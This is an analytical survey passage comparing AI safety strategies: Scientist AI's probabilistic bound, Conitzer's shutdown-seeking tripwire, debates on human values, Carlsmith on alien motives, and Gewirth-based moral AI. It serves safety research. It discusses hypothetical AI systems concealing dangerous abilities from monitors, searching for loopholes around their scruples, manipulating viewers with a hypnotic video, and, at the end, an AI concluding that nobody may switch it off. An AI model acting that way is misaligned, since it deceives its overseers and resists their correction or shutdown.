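Their main theorem says that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most

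*C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The reasoning resembles the quantilizer's bound, in which selection can multiply a small starting risk only by a limited factor.

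Nobody has measured *R* or *C*. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* should be tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* should be modest, because nothing in training rewards those errors. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem assumes the limit on *C* rather than proving it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, says that the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The designers must also specify which event counts as harmful, and the theorem can't show whether they have chosen well.

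LawZero has so far produced mostly theory and preparation. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. Besides the safety case, it has published a general overview and an experiment in which language models detected when researchers had disturbed their internal processing. The 2026 paper sets out what the data-labelling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia donated computing power in July for training and testing the main components. Fortin (2026) reports in *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio* that Canada and Germany will provide up to $300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail.

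Even a predictor without goals can change the world, because people act on what it predicts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that an election forecast could influence the result. They suggested asking what would happen in a world where the predictor did not exist or had no effect, as with a counterfactual oracle.

The 2026 paper treats publishing a prediction as an action whose effects the predictor can also estimate. Suppose the predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5 per cent, savers stay calm and the risk is 5 per cent. If it publishes 80 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the risk rises to 80 per cent. Either figure would be accurate, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate software that follows explicit rules people can inspect, such as preferring the less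 harmful prediction.

This is a good answer to the worry that the predictor might secretly favour one outcome. It doesn't prevent the prediction from affecting the savers, and someone still has to write the rule that chooses between a calm market and a bank run. A malicious user could also ask which of a thousand plans is most likely to succeed, then carry it out.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects to using Scientist AI as a guardrail, arguing that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful agent. A guardrail as intelligent as the agent might do better, but then it is unclear why anyone would need the untrusted agent. One possible reason is to carry out long tasks rather than just answer questions about them. *AI Safety* recommends Scientist AI as one of several partly independent layers of protection.

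### A system that aims to stop

Guardrails and tripwires both depend on detecting danger, and a capable system might hide the signs. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores giving the system a reason to reveal them. The system's main goal would be to shut itself down, and its secondary goal would be to do useful work. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson discussed a similar idea earlier in *Shutdown-seeking AI*.

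The developers put a shutdown button behind a fairly weak barrier, inside a much stronger box. They design the barrier so that an AI with any ability that would worry them can reach the button. For example, if they fear that a medical adviser could learn to manipulate people, they might let it reach the button by solving puzzles about what people think and want. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating a real person. The adviser gives medical advice unless it can solve the puzzles, in which case it switches itself off.

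Conitzer describes this as a tripwire that the AI wants to succeed. Concealing a dangerous ability would keep the system from its main goal, so it reveals the ability by ending the run.

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous system:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to reach the button.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
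3. That system reaches the button and presses it immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Suppose a system can press its shutdown button at level 6 of some ability and becomes dangerous at level 8. Developers who test a level 7 system will see it shut down and stop there. If they jump from level 5 to level 9, the first system able to press the button will already be dangerous.

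Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and uses them mainly to show how much could go wrong. If developers fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, no route to the button will match it. The system may also fail to pursue the goal it was given. Instructions are only one influence on a language model's behaviour, and a model trained to complete every task might finish its work before shutting down, perhaps by making large changes to the world.

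How a system shuts down also matters, because it could do great damage to make sure it stays off. Conitzer therefore suggests combining the method with research on impact measures, so that the system presses the button and does nothing else. If the impact measure were the attainable utility penalty, pressing the button would incur a penalty as large as the whole scale, because a system that has shut down can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. This would subtract *λ* from the system's reward, so the reward for shutting down would have to be greater than *λ*.

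People may be the weakest part of the plan. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to make the button harder to reach, and if it does this every time, the tripwire becomes useless. Conitzer also worries that a system might work for years before it reaches the button and switches itself off, and that people might have come to depend on it completely by then. He recommends barriers that a system gets past either immediately or never.

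## Do these strategies avoid human values

Developers who put a shutdown button behind a barrier have to decide which abilities would worry them, and that requires some idea of what people mind. Armstrong argues that every alternative to value learning requires such a decision. His stronger claim, developed in discussions with Rebecca Gorman, is that the designers of a powerful enough system cannot make all these decisions in advance, so the AI itself has to understand what people care about. Byrnes and another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, disputed this in online exchanges with him.

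### Copying a strawberry safely

In *General alignment plus human values*, Armstrong discusses a test that Yudkowsky proposed, in which an extremely capable AI has to copy a strawberry without doing anything disastrous on the way. Some researchers hope to build an AI that can do this first and give it human values afterwards. Armstrong thinks this order is impossible:

1. A powerful AI that nobody has boxed will affect the world, if only by chance or because people know it exists.
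2. Its designers do not want those effects to be large or dangerous.
3. Which effects count as large or dangerous depends on what people value.
4. The AI therefore cannot keep its effects acceptable without knowing a good deal about human values.

Suppose an AI that simply minimises physical change works out that its activities have slightly shifted the Earth's balance, and that this will change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Physically, that change is enormous compared with the effect of killing everyone, since all living people together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. The AI might therefore kill everyone if that helped it to correct the orbits.

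One commenter thought that people seem indifferent to most large effects only because they can't control them. Nobody blames a person who switches on a fan for the weather that follows. But an AI that could trace the fan's effect on a distant hurricane would have to decide whether to switch on the fan, and the more it knew, the more such choices it would face. Armstrong answered that people would hardly mind a change that kept the general pattern, such as the same weather six days later. But to rely on this, the AI would have to know that people care about the pattern and not the dates.

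The argument is about systems that act freely in the world. Armstrong accepts that a boxed AI might copy the strawberry using the materials in its box, without being aligned at all.

### Behaving in ordinary ways

Byrnes suggested that an AI could learn to act in ways that do not seem dangerous, without learning anyone's full set of preferences. Armstrong replied with an example in which an AI makes a video to persuade somebody to do something reasonable. The video looks ordinary, and so does its result, since explanatory videos often persuade people. But the AI has chosen the colours to hypnotise that particular viewer. Anyone who compared the video with typical human behaviour would find nothing wrong, even though the AI has taken away the viewer's choice.

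The video works only because the AI knows far more about the viewer than any film-maker could. Armstrong concedes that developers might be able to make sure an AI has no hidden superhuman abilities, but considers this a different and much harder problem. An AI that had never learned how people think, as Kumar and Garrabrant recommend, would struggle to design such a video. His objection is therefore strongest against systems whose abilities nobody has limited.

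Byrnes answered that he had a different kind of training in mind. *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001* (Byrnes, 2021) describes three reasons why someone might avoid manipulating others. A person who fears getting caught will still manipulate people when nobody can find out, and a person who hates to see people upset will do it when it makes them happier. Only a person who simply does not want to be manipulative would always refuse to make the hypnotic video, because that refusal depends on what they know they are doing, not on how it looks.

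To give an AI this third motive, developers could show it labelled examples, or find its internal concept of "manipulative" and mark it as bad. Byrnes saw two unsolved problems. The first is that the concept would be unclear in unusual cases, so he would have the AI do nothing, or stop and ask, whenever its motives conflicted. The second, which he was stuck on, is that the AI has to learn to dislike manipulating people, rather than watching a video in which Alice manipulates Bob.

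Armstrong also thought that an AI able to make a cup of tea without unacceptable side effects would already need to know so much about human preferences that there would be little left to teach it. Byrnes suspected that this argument treats preferences as a long list in which every item (keeping one's teeth, watching football, having a pretty view) takes the same effort to add. On that view, if a cautious AI needed 9,900 items and a fully aligned one needed 10,000, stopping early would avoid almost none of the effort.

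In Byrnes's proposal, an AI that watched enough videos could form a single concept of behaviour that hardly anyone would object to. Developers would have to tie the AI's motives to that concept only once, however many norms it covered. The AI would still learn what people approve of, so the proposal does not avoid human values even in the weak sense. But it would greatly reduce how many of those values developers have to build into the AI's motives.

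### Asking people what they want

Shah accepted that any realistic safe AI will have some information about human values, and pointed out that even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a great deal. But he disputed that an AI has to have information about nearly all of them.

Shah proposed that an AI should act as a well-motivated personal assistant would. For example, if its work will determine which of two new AI designs a company releases, and either would put the world in an unfamiliar situation, it should explain the consequences of each and let people choose. If it can predict that their answer will depend on which design it describes first, it should ask how they would like it to present the choice. If that does not help, it can pick at random. Shah thought that failures caused by incomplete knowledge of human values would be unlikely, avoidable by asking, or not very important.

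Armstrong replied that this works only if the AI already has good motives. A hostile AI that had to ask for approval would look for ways to defeat the purpose of asking. One that cared only about following the rule might fill the universe with imitation people who always gave it feedback. Even a well-meaning AI has to know when to ask. For example, asking whether to move six centimetres to the right is usually pointless, but it matters if there is a cat between the machine and the wall.

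Shah answered that a human called Alice could help an alien without knowing its final preferences, as long as she wanted to. She would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones, unless the alien had very strange values, such as regarding a particular spoken word as the worst thing possible. Armstrong doubted this, because Alice would first need a theory of the alien's mind, an account of how its words and actions relate to what it wants. Shah agreed that she should learn one first, and be very cautious until she had.

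Armstrong then wrote a story with the roles reversed. An alien notices that humans say different things when calm and in private than when emotional and in public. In her species the public, emotional statements are the sincere ones, and she assumes the same of humans. The evidence seems to support her, since people mock the powerful in private but praise them in public and act as if they meant the praise. When people calmly explain her mistake to her in private, she takes this for a polite convention. When they try emotional speeches in public, they sound so unnatural that she ignores them too. The story illustrates the theorem on inferring preferences, which proves that an observer needs assumptions that observation cannot supply.

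One reader was surprised that the alien was so confident. If the alien had considered both theories possible, she could have avoided anything that either condemned. Suppose a man tearfully begs in public to be sent to war but says privately that he wants to stay at home. A cautious alien would wait and keep asking instead of sending him, as a confident one would. Caution is probably the best defence of Shah's position, though a helper with many doubts would not get much done.

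Armstrong and Shah agree that an AI can be safe without knowing all human values if it starts with assumptions that let it work out the rest as needed. They disagree about whether a rule to ask people is a good enough assumption.

Relying on people's answers also exposes the AI to their weaknesses. One participant imagined someone receiving a brilliant philosophical letter that another AI had written purely to persuade. Shah suggested that the reader's own AI could warn them that there were equally persuasive arguments on the other side. The participant replied that such a warning would always be true, and that reading the other arguments would be just as risky.

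### Motives that need not be human-like

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI can be safe even if its motives are rather alien. He calls motives "human-like" if they use human concepts, whether or not people share those motives. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have human-like motives in this sense if its idea of a paperclip matched ours.

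Carlsmith accepts that an AI's goals would have to be almost exactly right if it were to reshape the whole future to fit them. But he doesn't think anyone should try to build such an AI. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. The refusal should apply to the action and not to its results, so an honest system would refuse to lie now even if refusing led it to tell five lies later.

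He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. The second AI would still be safe if the two concepts also matched in the situations it encountered. No two people have exactly the same idea of honesty, yet people can often trust each other. Image classifiers can likewise recognise most new photographs of cats, though they sometimes make mistakes that no person would.

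This comparison is less reassuring if the AI searches hard for ways around its own scruples. Suppose its sense of honesty fails to rule out one harmful plan in 10,000. The AI will almost certainly reject a harmful plan if it considers only one, but if it searches a million for the most profitable one it can accept, about a hundred will pass. Carlsmith counts this among the biggest problems for his approach. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take power without lying, and the hypnotic video could be part of it, because every word in the video could be true.

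He therefore also wants to restrict a system's opportunities to go rogue. Boxing and capability limits help, because motives that would fail under strong temptation may be good enough under weak temptation. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers find better methods. He still thinks having to rely on powerful AI with alien motives would be "extremely scary".

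MIRI has long worked on corrigibility, which means that an AI cooperates with people who want to correct it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a defence of MIRI's pessimism, argues that intelligent systems will usually not be corrigible. Carlsmith replies that there are arguments that slightly wrong values would lead to disaster, but no comparable argument about slightly wrong refusals. The concept is also rather vague. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) pointed out that nobody knew how to ensure that an AI's answers were even accurate or informative, and Christiano conceded that researchers had not yet defined corrigibility precisely.

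Carlsmith's approach requires less knowledge of human values than most, but it still requires some. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes between aligning an AI with people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Carlsmith mainly wants the AI to follow instructions. But someone who asks for tea does not add that the AI should avoid breaking the vase next to the kettle, so a useful system has to work out what the person intended. People also have to decide which actions count as rogue.

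### Who decides what counts as harm

None of the three strategies avoids human values in the strong sense. In *Simplified preferences needed*, Armstrong extends his objection to cover low-impact systems, corrigibility, and some kinds of tool AI and oracle, because each must class some behaviour as safe and some as dangerous. For example, a robot that treated every irreversible change as damage would protect the air currents in a room as carefully as the vases. Armstrong's argument is a general form of the side-effect objection to impact measures.

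In the weak sense the strategies differ, because designers can sometimes make the judgement themselves and leave the AI ignorant of it.

| Strategy | Judgement of value | Who makes it | Does the AI have to learn what people want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation used to predict approval | Whom to copy, what to tell the emulation and how long to let it think | Designers, then the emulated person | Yes, by consulting the emulation |
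| Emulated person as the AI | Whom to copy and how much to enhance them, then every choice they make | Designers, then the emulated person | No, it has human values from the start |
| Boxing | What counts as harm outside the box and who may read the answers | Designers and operators | No |
| Limits on knowledge and access | Which knowledge is too dangerous and whom to trust with it | Designers | No |
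| Quantilizers and impact measures | Which ordinary behaviour to trust, or how heavily to penalise side effects | Designers | No |

Emulation depends on human values more than the other strategies do. One commenter on Armstrong's strawberry essay called using uploaded people as AI a radical example of starting from human values. This seems right, because an emulation includes all of a person's values.

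For the other strategies, "no" in the last column means only that the AI does not need this knowledge. A boxed language model will still have learned a lot about people's wishes from its training text. The designers' judgements may also be controversial. Two governments might disagree about whether strong encryption is too dangerous to teach, and a filter would enforce the view of whoever built it.

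Designers can make these judgements in advance only if they can foresee what the system will do. A small team can check an oracle's list of short answers, but not every plan that an agent running a hospital might make. The team could restrict the agent to narrower, less useful work, or require staff to approve each plan, which would be slow. Otherwise the agent must judge which risks patients would accept, and in that case Armstrong's stronger claim is correct.

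### Morality from reason alone

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, propose a fourth route, in which a rational AI works out for itself that it must respect others. They think people disagree too much about morality to give an AI a clear target. Human values also suit creatures who live only once, and may be poor guidance for machines that engineers can copy and restart. As an AI improves, it will get better at escaping imposed rules, so Kornai and colleagues want its safety to depend on its reasoning, which should improve too.

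They take their principle from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that anyone who acts for a purpose must respect the rights of others to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. In outline, his argument runs:

1. An agent regards its purposes as good.
2. It needs freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
3. It must therefore claim a right to both.
4. Its only ground for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes.
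5. It must therefore accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

In 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated the argument into formal logic and verified it with a theorem prover. This shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but an AI could avoid the contradiction by rejecting a premise.

The claim to a right is the weakest point in Gewirth's argument. A chess program needs its queen for most of its plans, but it does not have to claim a right to the queen or respect its opponent's right to one. It can defend its own queen and capture the other. Similarly, a machine could recognise that it needs freedom and that people need theirs, without concluding that anyone ought to respect either. Kornai and colleagues say that the principle binds an AI if we accept Gewirth's argument, but the chess example is a good reason not to accept it.

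Even if the argument is sound, an AI might know what it ought to do and do something else. Kornai and colleagues call a human version of this the cheesecake problem, after people who eat another slice knowing they shouldn't. Their proposed system would combine a theorem prover, which reasons, with a learning system, which supplies drives and hunches. They plan to find out by experiment which should control the other. But if the learning system controls the theorem prover, a proof that the AI ought to respect people may not affect what it does.

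They also expect competition to favour more rational systems, but competition favours whatever survives and spreads, which need not be moral reasoning. Their own paper describes two desert islands, each with one couple. On one island, the man respects the woman's wish not to have sex, and the population dies out. On the other, he rapes her, and their descendants multiply.

Kornai and colleagues' plan for testing moral reasoning reintroduces human values. They suggest starting from ethical guidelines in fields such as medicine, and quote a philosopher's remark that people usually judge moral theories by how well they fit considered intuitions. When two principles conflict, the AI would have to prove its answer relative to some ranking of them, which somebody has to supply. For example, a doctor who hides a patient's cigarettes protects the patient's well-being but restricts the patient's freedom.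 Gewirth's principle, as Kornai and colleagues state it, covers both well-being and freedom but does not rank them.

Until such reasoning works, the plan relies on boxing the AI, so that it can act only by using theorem provers and can output only verified proofs. Kornai and colleagues acknowledge that much of the rest is still a research plan.

If the plan succeeded, boxing the AI would be harder to justify. Under Gewirth's principle, an AI that acted for purposes of its own would have the same rights as any other agent. Kornai and colleagues already hold that intelligent systems deserve dignity, and they expect that an AI able to argue for its own privacy should have that privacy. *Safe AI and moral AI* treats acting morally and not endangering people as separate goals. They could conflict here, because an AI that believed in every agent's right to freedom might conclude that nobody has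 the right to switch it off.
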